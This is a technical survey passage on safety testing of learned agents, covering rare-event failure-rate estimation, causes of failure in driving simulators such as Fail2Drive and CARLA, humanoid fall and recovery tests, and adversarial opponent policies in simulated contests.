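A tester can also use efficient estimates to decide which version of an agent to keep, since the last version trained is not always the most reliable. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of the humanoid at regular intervals during training, leaving out the early period when it fell often. They selected the version with the lowest estimated failure rate, estimating the rate once by plain random testing and once by the weighted method.

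After 500,000 episodes of plain random testing across the whole group, 36 versions had not fallen, so the tester could only pick one of them at random. The weighted method soon made the weak versions fall, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the random pick.

To judge the choices, the researchers ran each version for another 160,000 plain episodes. Two versions did not fall in any of these, and the researchers counted each as falling once in 160,000 episodes. The weighted method's advantage may therefore be larger than they reported.

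The version with the lowest of 50 estimated failure rates will tend to fail more often than estimated, because some estimates are low by chance and others are low because the predictor misses that version's particular weakness. A developer who wants to quote a failure rate for the selected version should measure it again with new runs, at least some of them chosen at random.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

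Subset simulation, the older method that needs a score for how close each run came to failure, can estimate a failure rate without a failure predictor. It relies on the events in its series being nested. A car that touches the wall must first have come within 20 centimetres of it, and before that within 50. If F₁ is the mildest event and F_T is the failure itself, then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_T | F_{T−1}).

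Six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a failure rate of 1 in a million, and a probability of 1 in 10 is easy to measure. The procedure chooses the steps as it goes:

1. Run 1,000 random cases and find the distance that the closest tenth of them came within. This is the first level.
2. Make small random changes to those 100 cases. Keep a change only if the new run still reaches the level, and accept changes at rates that preserve the proportions of the test distribution. Continue until there are 1,000 cases.
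3. Use the closest tenth of these to set the next level, and repeat until the level is the failure itself.

For a failure rate of 1 in a million, this takes about 5,500 runs. If all the runs were independent, the typical error would be about 23 per cent, and plain random testing would need about 18 million runs to do as well. In practice the error is larger, because cases made by small changes resemble each other. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that choosing the levels is a compromise, because levels too far apart make each step a rare event and levels too close together require too many steps.

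*Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) credits the method to a 2001 paper by Au and Beck and describes it as widely used for structures and soils.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the strict levels with a penalty that grows gradually, so a case that falls just short of a level can still contribute. The method also uses the gradient of the safety score to find the direction in which a small change makes a case more dangerous, and trains a neural network to reshape the space of cases so that successive stages overlap more.

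According to the neural bridge sampling paper, the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate p grows in proportion to 1/p for plain random testing, and with the square of the logarithm of p for neural bridge sampling. If the failure rate falls 10,000-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, plain random testing needs 10,000 times as many runs and neural bridge sampling needs about four times as many.

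The table gives the average squared relative error over ten attempts, with the same number of simulator runs for each method. A value of 1 means the typical error is as large as the failure rate. Multilevel splitting follows the same scheme as subset simulation.

| Test problem | Numbers that describe a case | True failure rate | Plain random testing | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
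|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 2 | 16 per million | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Rocket landing, first design | 100 | 23 per million | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rocket landing, second design | 100 | 240 per million | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Racing car, first driver | 24 | about 25 per million | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing car, second driver | 24 | about 10 per million | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

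The two racing drivers are neural networks that steer from camera images. Their average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899, but the first was about two and a half times as likely to have a disastrous run (a score below 150). Neural bridge sampling could detect this difference with the same number of runs for which plain random testing could not.

Other researchers had formally proved that the controller for the car on a hill succeeds from every starting position in a given range, as long as the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed about once in 60,000 attempts.

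### Learning which traffic is dangerous

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied importance sampling to motorway traffic in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway with the agent and five other cars. A neural network trained to imitate people in recorded traffic controlled the other cars. About 500 numbers described each case, including 404 of the network's weights, so the tester could vary how the other cars drove as well as where they started.

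The researchers used the cross-entropy method and scored each test by its shortest time to collision. The method learned to box the agent in and to make the cars behind the agent about 20 per cent faster. The resulting tests produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random tests did.

These gains do not count the simulations used to learn q. For an agent that drives by laser scanner, O'Kelly and colleagues ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations to learn q, then used 100,000 weighted runs to estimate the rate of the rarest event at 20 per million, with a standard error of 9. The standard error from 100,000 plain random runs was 14. With all 600,000 runs used for plain random testing, it would have been about 4.5, half that of the weighted estimate. For a second agent, which also used camera images, learning q took only 20,000 runs, and the weighted estimate was better even with those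 runs counted.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) designed the method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* to use as few simulator runs as possible. It also works with yes-or-no outcomes. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure in each case and the uncertainty of that prediction. Each round adds three tests: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe cases, and one drawn from the likely failures. They then estimate the failure rate by importance sampling on the model, which takes little compute to run.

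Uesato and colleagues use their predictor only to choose tests and then count the agent's actual failures, so their estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor. An estimate calculated from a model of the agent's failures can be wrong if the model is poor, because it leaves out any failure region the model missed. Moss and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that detects runways, describing each case by the aircraft's distance and angle of approach. A model can cover the whole space when only these two numbers vary. They report that the method is helping to support the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft in the United States.

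### Scenarios with many dimensions

A disturbance sequence can contain hundreds of numbers, and importance sampling becomes harder as the sequence gets longer, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its parts and small errors multiply. Suppose that a sequence has 600 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve in normal driving, and that only ten of them affect whether the car crashes. A search has learned to shift those ten correctly, but it also shifts the other 590 by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each of these extra shifts is too small to notice and multiplies the variance by only about e^0.01, but together they multiply it by e^5.9, or about 365. The tester then needs about 365 times as many runs because of shifts that have no effect on whether the car crashes. If the extra shifts were twice as large, the factor would be about 18 billion.

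O'Kelly and colleagues limited this problem by allowing the average of each of the 404 network weights to move by at most 0.01. This kept the calculation stable and the simulated drivers reasonably human-like, but it also prevented the search from moving far towards dangerous behaviour. They left methods that cope better with many dimensions to future work.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses the problem by choosing disturbances one time step at a time. A neural network takes the current state of the simulation as input and sets the probabilities for the next disturbance only, so it never has to represent a whole sequence. Before the search begins, the network is trained to match the true probabilities, so every weight starts close to 1. On an inverted pendulum,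 the network learned to push the pendulum in whichever direction it was already leaning, so it found falls to both sides. On four test problems, the method gave more accurate estimates than plain random testing and earlier forms of importance sampling.

Most moments in traffic are harmless. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data in a method they published in 2023, called dense reinforcement learning, so the network controlling the surrounding cars learned only from the critical ones. These cars drive normally until a critical moment arises, so each normal step has a weight of exactly 1. Feng and colleagues reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

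The difficulty depends on the shape of the failure region and on which numbers affect failure, as well as on the number of dimensions. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, multilevel splitting did very well on the first rocket, where each case has 100 numbers, but did worse than plain random testing on the car on a hill, where each case has two. The hill car's failures lie in a thin, sharply curved region, so small random changes to a failing case usually produce one that doesn't fail. The drone that Dietrich and colleagues tested has 12 numbers, but its failures depended only on those related to height. The problem is much easier if the tester can identify the few numbers that matter. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for cases that have many variables and several separate ways to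 fail.

Testers of realistic driving software are still much better at finding failures than at measuring how often they occur. In the truck trial by Warner and colleagues, 3 per cent of the error sequences from the diffusion model caused a collision, but this is not the truck's failure rate. To calculate that rate from the collisions, a tester would have to know how likely the model was to generate each sequence and compare that with the sequence's true probability.

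Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented research on testing end-to-end drivers to 21 practitioners at a large car company. Of the 16 studies on testing methods, they describe only one, by Ji and colleagues, as estimating a failure probability. Its method uses recorded traffic to learn how people follow other cars, then applies subset simulation. The practitioners replied that they already used similar techniques, and that the main limitation was again the number of dimensions in their scenarios.

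## What kinds of failure do driving simulations reveal?

A failure rate shows how often an agent crashes, but repairing the agent also requires knowing why. The agent may fail to perceive a road user, predict someone's movement wrongly, plan badly, or fail to carry out a good plan. It may also have learned to rely on a cue that was always present in training but is missing from the test.

A test result seldom identifies the cause of a failure. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) points out that a tester can assign only one true-or-false value to a whole run. In conventional driving software, separate modules handle perception, prediction, planning and control, so an engineer can inspect the output of each. An end-to-end driving system isn't divided this way, so researchers look for indirect evidence, for example by changing one thing in a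 scene and rerunning it.

### Causes and cases

Fail2Drive, the CARLA benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues, includes routes where an animal crosses the road in place of CARLA's usual pedestrian. Two learned drivers, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, handled deer and zebras better than pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. HiP-AD was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs.

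A driver doesn't always need to perceive an obstacle correctly to avoid it, and correct perception isn't always enough. Both drivers often got the angle of a badly parked car wrong, predicting the angle at which CARLA normally parks cars, but could still steer around it. On a blocked road, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

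A wrong prediction probably explains another group of crashes. In standard CARLA scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the agent's right of way at junctions. When Gerstenecker and colleagues had an ordinary car do the same, two other driving models, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, collided noticeably more often. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so a failure to detect the car can't explain its collisions. Both models appear to have learned that only emergency vehicles will take their right of way.

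Driving systems often plan badly when they have to choose between yielding and going. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested Apollo, a widely used open-source driving system, at a junction where it had to give way. Starting from rest, Apollo crossed first only if the other car was more than 240 metres away, although 120 metres would have been enough. Yet it sometimes entered the junction and then stopped or crawled in the other car's path to let it pass. The researchers counted this as a safety violation even without a collision, so a test that records only crashes would miss it.

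Control fails when the car doesn't carry out a sound plan. The 2018 racing car could fail this way by losing its grip in a bend, but some control faults are harder to see. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a run in which CARLA's built-in autopilot approached a junction at 5 metres per second, accelerated and crossed safely ahead of another car. When the researchers started a new run from partway through the first, with the same positions and speeds, the autopilot accelerated less and hit the other car.

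Seven of the eight driving systems in that study also braked inconsistently. Apollo, for example, needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the run began at that speed than when it began at 30 and the car had already slowed to 27.5.

Roadworks provide the clearest examples of driving agents relying on misleading cues. PlanT 2.0 scored a perfect 100 at CARLA's standard roadworks, but 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, even though it still received the sign's exact position. TransFuser++ relied on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it.

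### Fail2Drive

Most CARLA benchmarks test driving agents on the kinds of situation they trained on, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Gerstenecker and colleagues built Fail2Drive to separate the two. Its 200 routes average 219 metres in length and form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA situation and the other changes a single feature of it. If an agent does worse on the altered route, that change must be responsible.

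The altered routes cover 17 types of situation in four groups. The table shows the average change in score for the four drivers that did best on the familiar routes. The score is the harmonic mean of CARLA's driving score, which falls with each infraction, and the share of routes that the driver completes successfully, so it is low if either is low.

| What is new on the altered route | Examples | Average change in score |
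|---|---|---|
| Objects that the driver should ignore | Roadworks in the opposite lane, a crowd on the pavement, a picture of a child on a bus stop | −4% |
| The appearance or behaviour of something to slow down for | An animal instead of a pedestrian, stickers on a stop sign, a car that brakes without brake lights | −7% |
| The appearance or position of something to steer around | A car parked at an odd angle, roadworks without a sign | −34% |
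| The behaviour required | Waiting at a blocked road, following people who walk in the lane | −54% |

The next table gives the share of routes that each driver completed successfully, averaged over three attempts. The last column shows the relative change.

| Driver | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −20% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24% |
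| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −12% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −20% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −31% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −32% |
| Hand-written expert | Exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | −2% |

On average, the seven learned drivers succeeded on 63 per cent of the familiar routes and 48 per cent of the altered ones. PlanT 2.0 did best on familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on altered ones, even though it receives perfect information about its surroundings. Orion's success rate fell the least of the seven and SimLingo's nearly the most, although both build on large pretrained models that handle language and images. This suggests that such pretraining alone does not produce general driving skill.

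The most extreme test was a wall across the road. The wall showed a full-size picture of a road in four cases out of five and was brick in the other. The four strongest drivers each scored about 100 without the wall and 0 with it. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the road in the picture. TransFuser++ failed even though it has a laser scanner, which measures distance and can't be fooled by a picture in the same way. When there were unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, the scanner data clearly showed them, but TransFuser++ did not mark anything there.

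When people were walking in the lane ahead, SimLingo hit them in 87 per cent of runs. It can also describe its driving in words, and these descriptions often included following a car or a cyclist that did not exist.

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the drivers have learned associations, such as changing lanes at a roadworks sign, rather than a general idea of free and occupied space. The roadworks results strongly support this, because the road was still blocked and only the familiar markers were missing. But the drivers had learned something more general about slowing down. Their scores fell by only 7 per cent when the object ahead looked different, and most of them handled defaced stop signs as well as clean ones.

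The 54 per cent drop is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because for the wall, the blocked road and the people walking in the lane, the familiar route has no obstacle, so the altered route is harder as well as less familiar. The hand-written expert's results show that the altered routes can be driven, but its programmers had extended it to handle them. The 34 per cent drop is a fairer measure, because the driver has to steer around something on both routes. Each type of situation also has only about six pairs of routes, so a fall from 100 to 0 at one kind of roadworks may depend on very few routes.

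### Who caused the crash?

Each Fail2Drive route has a safe solution, but many other tests include crashes that the agent could not have prevented. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* collects several counts of these crashes.

| How the tests were made | Crashes | Not the tested driver's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer, a search that controls the other cars | 192 | 151 (79%) |
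| DriveFuzz, a search that sets the other cars' paths | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, random starting positions | 104 | 25 (24%) |

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* that the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, does not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. A system can therefore lose points for a crash that happened because another car left it no room.

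Xiao and colleagues determine who was at fault after a crash by replaying it with a model of a competent driver. Li and colleagues instead run only tests that the agent can pass. Suppose the agent is waiting 10 metres before the point where its path crosses another car's. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches that point after 3.2 seconds, at 6.3 metres per second. A car approaching at 15 metres per second covers about 47 metres in that time. If the agent then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 4 metres. Ignoring the length of the cars, the agent can safely go first if the approaching car is at least 47 metres from the crossing point and any stationary car ahead is at least 4 metres beyond it. If either distance is too short, the agent can wait, so any collision with a car that keeps to its path and speed is the agent's fault.

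A fair test of going first is hardest right at these limits. Each of the four learned drivers in the study failed some tests that were easier than ones it had passed, although engineers normally expect a system that passes a hard test to pass easier ones of the same kind. Each driver did this in one or two of the four traffic situations, in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of cases. Of the four conventional systems, only Apollo did so. A learned driver's success in a difficult case is therefore poor evidence that it can handle easy ones.

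A tester can also filter crashes with a fixed rule. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, trained an adversary to drive a second car on a motorway and rewarded it only for crashes that the agent should have avoided. They discard a crash if the other car cut in or braked too close ahead, or accelerated into the agent from behind. For cars in the same lane, "too close" means less than

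d = (v² − u²)/(2b) + vτ + 5 metres,

where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car in front, b their maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, and τ the reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, d is 10 metres, which is a gap of 0.4 seconds. A person who took a full second to react would travel 25 metres before braking and hit the car in front if it braked hard. By this rule an agent can be at fault for a crash that no human driver could have avoided. That may be a fair standard for a computer, but it is much stricter than the competent human driver that Xiao and colleagues use.

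Some failures come from the simulator, such as when a replayed car hits the agent from behind because it can't brake. Others come from the scoring. In Fail2Drive, for example, textures on stop signs raised SimLingo's stop-sign infractions from 6 to 33 per cent of runs. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but it stopped too far from the line to satisfy CARLA's rule.

Such errors are hard to identify if the logs don't record enough. *JTA* (2026) describes tests of drone software in which the logs didn't show whether the drone had really lost contact with the ground station or the testing tools had introduced an error.

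### Fifty-two crashes, four scenarios

Even if every crash is the agent's fault, the number of crashes can be a poor measure of how many things are wrong with it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the example of DoppelTest, a tool that fills a scene with several cars that all run the driving software under test. Of the 330 scenarios it generated, 52 ended in a crash, but only 4 of those were distinct. The other 48 repeated one of the 4 with differences in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive.

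Distinguishing repeated crashes from new ones matters most when researchers compare search methods. If one method finds 52 crashes that are variations on 4 situations, and another finds 10 that are all different, the second has given engineers more to repair. Repeats do no harm when the aim is to estimate a failure rate from randomly drawn episodes, because a common type of crash should appear often.

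Deciding what counts as a repeat requires judgement, particularly for learned drivers. In one of the same study's tests, LMDrive, a learned driver, merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merging point. When the researchers added another car 10 metres behind that one, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The extra car should have made no difference, so a neural network may respond differently to scenarios that are logically the same. Four is the right count of the situations a driver must be able to handle, but 48 near-copies could still reveal which irrelevant details affect the agent. The researchers also promote their own method of choosing a small number of critical tests, so they have an interest in showing that other methods produce many redundant ones.

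### Grouping failures into types

Humeniuk and colleagues group failures by the order of events leading up to them. They first remove near-duplicates by comparing the two cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps before the crash. They then translate each remaining failure into a list of codes, one per time step. For example, 6 means that the other car cut in ahead, 7 that it slowed down in the agent's lane, 999 that the cars collided, and 0 that nothing notable happened. A crash after a cut-in followed by braking might read

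0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999.

The difference between two failures is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one failure's list of codes into the other's. A program links each failure to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely connected groups.

Grouping the failures reduced about 200 of them to about 12 patterns for each of the two learned drivers tested. The researchers watched recordings from the groups and found that most showed unsafe lane changes or a failure to brake for a slowing car. In one pattern, the agent copied the other car's lane change too closely and hit it from the side. In another, which only one of the drivers showed, the agent moved over to avoid the other car and then turned back into it.

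The number 12 depends partly on the settings, which the researchers tuned on about 100 failures sorted by hand into seven groups. The groups describe what happened but not why. A failure to brake could come from a wrong prediction or a bad plan, and an engineer would have to examine the agent to tell which.

*LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) sorts failures by the type, position and behaviour of the road users who were essential to them. The method generates scenarios from videos of ordinary traffic and excludes failures that another road user caused by breaking the law. Of 1,000 scenarios, an average of 167 led to a safety violation by Apollo, and these fell into 10 types.

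### How the simulator limits what can fail

Humeniuk and colleagues' patterns contain no perception errors because their simulator, HighwayEnv, can't produce any. It shows a motorway from above and gives the agent the exact positions and speeds of both cars. The same limit applies to Waymax and other simulators that represent traffic as a set of objects. These simulators can reveal bad predictions and plans, but not a camera missing a cyclist at dusk or a laser scanner picking up a false reflection. A tester can imitate such errors only by altering the positions the agent receives, as in the truck trial.

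HighwayEnv also leaves out most of the difficulty of controlling a car. The adversary can only change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on, and the simulator turns each choice into steering and acceleration. The 2018 racing game had the opposite limitation. It could show a car taking a bend too fast, but not one misjudging another driver, because the track was empty.

CARLA generates camera images and laser scans, so all five causes of failure can appear in it if the driver under test uses those sensors. PlanT 2.0, for example, bypasses them. The share of failures that a study attributes to perception or planning therefore depends partly on its set-up, and comparing these shares between simulators can be misleading.

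### Scenarios from crash records

Designers and search algorithms can test only situations that someone thought to make possible in the simulator. Records of real crashes can suggest others. *SoVAR* (2024) rebuilt scenarios from accident reports and found five types of safety violation in Apollo.

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses reports of crashes involving automated cars, collected by the US road safety agency NHTSA. Each report has standard entries, such as the type of road and what each vehicle was doing, and a written account of the crash. Of 2,295 reports, 1,911 had an account that the public can read. From these, the researchers kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because these were easy to reproduce in their simulator, MetaDrive.

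They sorted these into 20 groups, using both the standard entries and the written accounts, and made one scenario from each group. A language model, GPT-5.2, did this in three steps:

1. Rewrite the account, keeping only what matters for the simulation and changing anything that the simulator can't reproduce.
2. Convert the new account into settings such as the shape of the road and the speeds and starting positions of the cars.
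3. If the first run does not end in a collision, adjust the settings to bring the cars closer together.

Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched the road type, movements and roadworks of their group. Four of the 20 led to a collision on the first run. All four contained roadworks, one by mistake, and the tested driver often hit the cones. In 14 of the other 16, the third step reduced the smallest gap between the cars. Only 9 of the 235 crashes had involved roadworks, so a random choice of 20 reports would probably have included one or none. Grouping the reports first ensured that the scenarios also covered rare situations.

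These scenarios are better described as inspired by real crashes than as reconstructions. When a report gave no useful details, the language model invented a plausible crash. It also replaced some crashes caused by another driver's carelessness, since they would reveal little about the system under test. Junctions account for 91 per cent of the 235 crashes, but that share was affected by the researchers' decision to remove movements such as reversing. The reports don't cover trips that ended safely, so they can show which situations have led to crashes but not how risky each one is.

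The driver in these tests was the Intelligent Driver Model, the fixed formula from the truck trial, so its trouble with cones is weak evidence about learned drivers. PlanT 2.0 failed differently in Fail2Drive, swerving widely around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way but stood roughly where CARLA would put a cone.

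## What kinds of failure do humanoid simulations reveal?

A learned humanoid controller, like an end-to-end driving system, is usually a single neural network, so engineers can seldom trace a fall to one faulty stage. Sorting falls by what triggered them is more practical. The trigger can be the starting pose, a push, the ground, a carried load, an abrupt command or an opponent.

### Why a standing body falls so easily

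A robot on its feet can control its balance only through its contact with the ground. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, a method for training humanoids to withstand pushes, use a simplified model:

m a = m g + f_L + f_R,

where m is the robot's mass, a is the acceleration of its centre of mass, g is gravity, and f_L and f_R are the forces of the ground on the left and right foot. The ground can push a foot but cannot pull it, and it exerts no force on a foot in the air. A foot also slips if the horizontal force exceeds μ times the vertical force, where μ is the coefficient of friction. On a 15-degree slope, a robot needs a μ of at least 0.27 (the tangent of 15 degrees) just to stand still.

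The support area is the outline around the parts of the feet that touch the ground. A motionless robot stays up only while its centre of mass is above this area, and a moving robot has less room. A common approximation treats the body as an upside-down pendulum. If the centre of mass is at height h and position x and moves at speed v, the robot can stop without taking a step or swinging its arms only if the point

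x + v √(h/g)

is still inside the support area. For a centre of mass 0.7 metres up, the square root is about 0.27 seconds.

*UniReLo* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that gets a simulated robot up after a fall and walking again. After the robot got up, its centre of mass was on average 3.3 centimetres inside the edge of its support area on flat ground and 1.8 centimetres inside on a 15-degree slope. With a margin of 3.3 centimetres, the robot must take a step or swing its arms to keep its balance if its centre of mass drifts towards the edge faster than about 12 centimetres per second.

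Motor strength sets another limit. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which also combines walking with getting up, capped each simulated motor at 400 newton-metres. HoST, an earlier method that learns to stand up by trial and error, reached this cap in almost every successful attempt, while ReLoco's controller peaked at about 300 newton-metres on average. A controller that already uses the motors' full strength has none left if the robot has to carry something.

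### Poses, pushes, ground and loads

A controller that has learned to get up by copying one recorded motion can fail when the robot starts from other poses. Fu, Hu and colleagues dropped a limp simulated robot in random orientations, let it settle, and then switched on its controller. The copying controller succeeded every time from poses in its recording, but in only 49.7 per cent of 1,000 random cases. Two other controllers, ReLoco and HoST, succeeded in 98.3 and 99.9 per cent of the same cases, so nearly all of the poses were recoverable.

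A controller can also walk very well but be unable to get up from the floor. Fu, Hu and colleagues trained one version on task rewards alone, without examples of human-like motion. It followed speed commands more accurately than any other version, with a typical error of 0.07 metres per second, but never got up in 1,250 attempts.

Because the result of a push test depends on how hard the tester pushes, Lee, Lee and colleagues report the largest impulse (force multiplied by duration) that the robot survives in 80 per cent of trials. This threshold was 16.7 per cent higher with their method than with the best alternative they tested. The threshold is more informative than a success rate at one arbitrary strength, but a robot that survives a hard push 80 per cent of the time may still, very rarely, fall after a gentle one.

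In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how the ground and a carried load affect a robot's ability to get up. They compared HoST with their own controller, FIRM, on a simulated Unitree G1, which is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. Each figure is the average of five runs with 512 robots, which had 7.5 seconds to get up and stay up.

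| Condition | HoST | FIRM |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 99% | 96% |
| Uneven ground | 23% | 93% |
| Wavy ground | 10% | 56% |
| 10 kg load | 78% | 76% |
| 12 kg load | 61% | 73% |
| 15 kg load | 36% | 60% |
| 20 kg load | 5% | 21% |

FIRM had trained on uneven ground but not on wavy ground, which probably explains much of the drop from 93 to 56 per cent. The loads were also far outside its training, which varied the load by no more than a kilogram. At 20 kilograms the robot carries more than half its own weight, so some of these failures may be impossible for any controller to prevent. At 12 kilograms, FIRM compensated by pushing the robot up with both arms on the ground.

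HoST got up in 78 per cent of runs with a 10-kilogram load, but in only 23 per cent on uneven ground without one. The load tests therefore cannot have used the same ground as the terrain test. They probably took place on flat ground, although the study's default test ground is uneven, and they don't show what happens when a loaded robot falls on rough terrain.

Xu, Chen and colleagues found that slopes cause a different kind of failure. On a 15-degree slope, HoST succeeded in 53 per cent of runs and FIRM in 40 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for UniReLo. With the older methods, the robot typically got almost upright before its feet slid or it drifted downhill. UniReLo trains the robot more often on the combinations of starting pose and ground where it has more difficulty. When the researchers spread training evenly across combinations instead, the share of runs on the 15-degree slope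 in which the robot got up and walked on fell from 89 to 65 per cent.

### Abrupt commands

Commands for a walking robot's speed and direction can require changes that its body can barely make. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (Belli, Modugno and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated G1 with commands that ranged from walking backwards at 1 metre per second to running forwards at 3 metres per second, combined with sidesteps and fast turns. The robot fell in 21 of 1,024 runs of 30 seconds (2.1 per cent). With so few falls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent.

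In a navigation test, the robot followed slalom, circular and sharply curved courses at nearly 2 metres per second, reaching a new target about every 1.4 seconds. It fell in 4.2 per cent of 1,024 runs. Sharp turns and sudden changes of command seem more likely to have caused the falls than speed alone. When Belli and colleagues raised the forward speed in steps and kept the heading fixed, a controller of the same design had a fall rate of 0.0 per cent at 3 metres per second.

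Two versions of the walking controller differed only in one technical detail of training. They followed speed commands about equally well, with typical errors of 0.46 and 0.49 metres per second, but one fell in 2.1 per cent of runs and the other in 10.2 per cent.

A command can also be a whole recorded movement to copy, as it is for the humanoid controller in *OneSteer* (2026). In one simulated example, the robot caught its foot on a 12-centimetre hurdle and fell. When the researchers steered the same controller towards lifting its feet, without retraining it, the robot stepped over the hurdle, which shows that the controller already had the skill but had not used it.

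Testers can use the same controller to predict, with little effort, which movements will fail. It generates each plan from random noise, so a tester can produce several plans for the same movement and measure how much they disagree. When 7,884 recorded movements were ranked by this disagreement, 91 per cent of the top 2 per cent were real failures. Unlike the failure predictor of 2018, this method needs no log of past failures. Across the whole ranking, however, it was less accurate than methods that use a learned estimate of what will happen to the robot.

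### Why these rates cannot be compared with 1 in 110,000

A fall rate of 2.1 per cent is about 2,300 times that of the typical humanoid in the 2018 study by Uesato and colleagues, which fell once in 110,000 episodes. The two tests differed too much for this gap to show that controllers have become worse since then. The 2018 humanoid only had to stand still, started from poses known to be survivable, and used the most reliable version of its controller from training. The G1 has a different body, with 29 joints, and had to run, turn and sidestep on command. Episode length explains little of the gap, since the 2018 episodes lasted up to 1,000 control steps and the G1's lasted 1,500.

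The success rates for getting up measure something different. The robot starts on the floor, so every episode would count as a failure at the first step under the 2018 rule, which records a fall whenever the head is below 0.7 metres.

The same method can get different scores in different studies, even on flat ground. HoST succeeded in 99.4 per cent of runs in the FIRM study and 92.1 per cent in the UniReLo study. The two studies used different starting poses and success criteria. A fall rate depends on both the controller and the test, so a fair comparison requires running controllers on the same test distribution with the same definition of failure.

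### Opponents that win without playing

Other people and robots can also cause a failure, but only by moving their own bodies where the robot will observe them, because they cannot edit its sensor readings. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) examines whether this is enough to defeat a strong agent.

Gleave and colleagues used simulated contests between two humanoids, including a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The agents under attack, called victims, had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. They kept each victim fixed and trained a new opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The new opponent received a reward only at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per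 cent of the victim's training.

In the running game, the new blocker won 86 per cent of contests, compared with 47 per cent for the normal one, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. The researchers repeated the contests with a runner that could not see its opponent, because they had replaced its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position.

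| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | at most 1% |

The blind runner did worse against normal opponents but won 99 per cent of its contests against the adversary. This is strong evidence that the adversary won by changing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Odd behaviour alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time. The adversary had found particular poses that disrupted the runner's network, and testing with random movements would probably have missed them.

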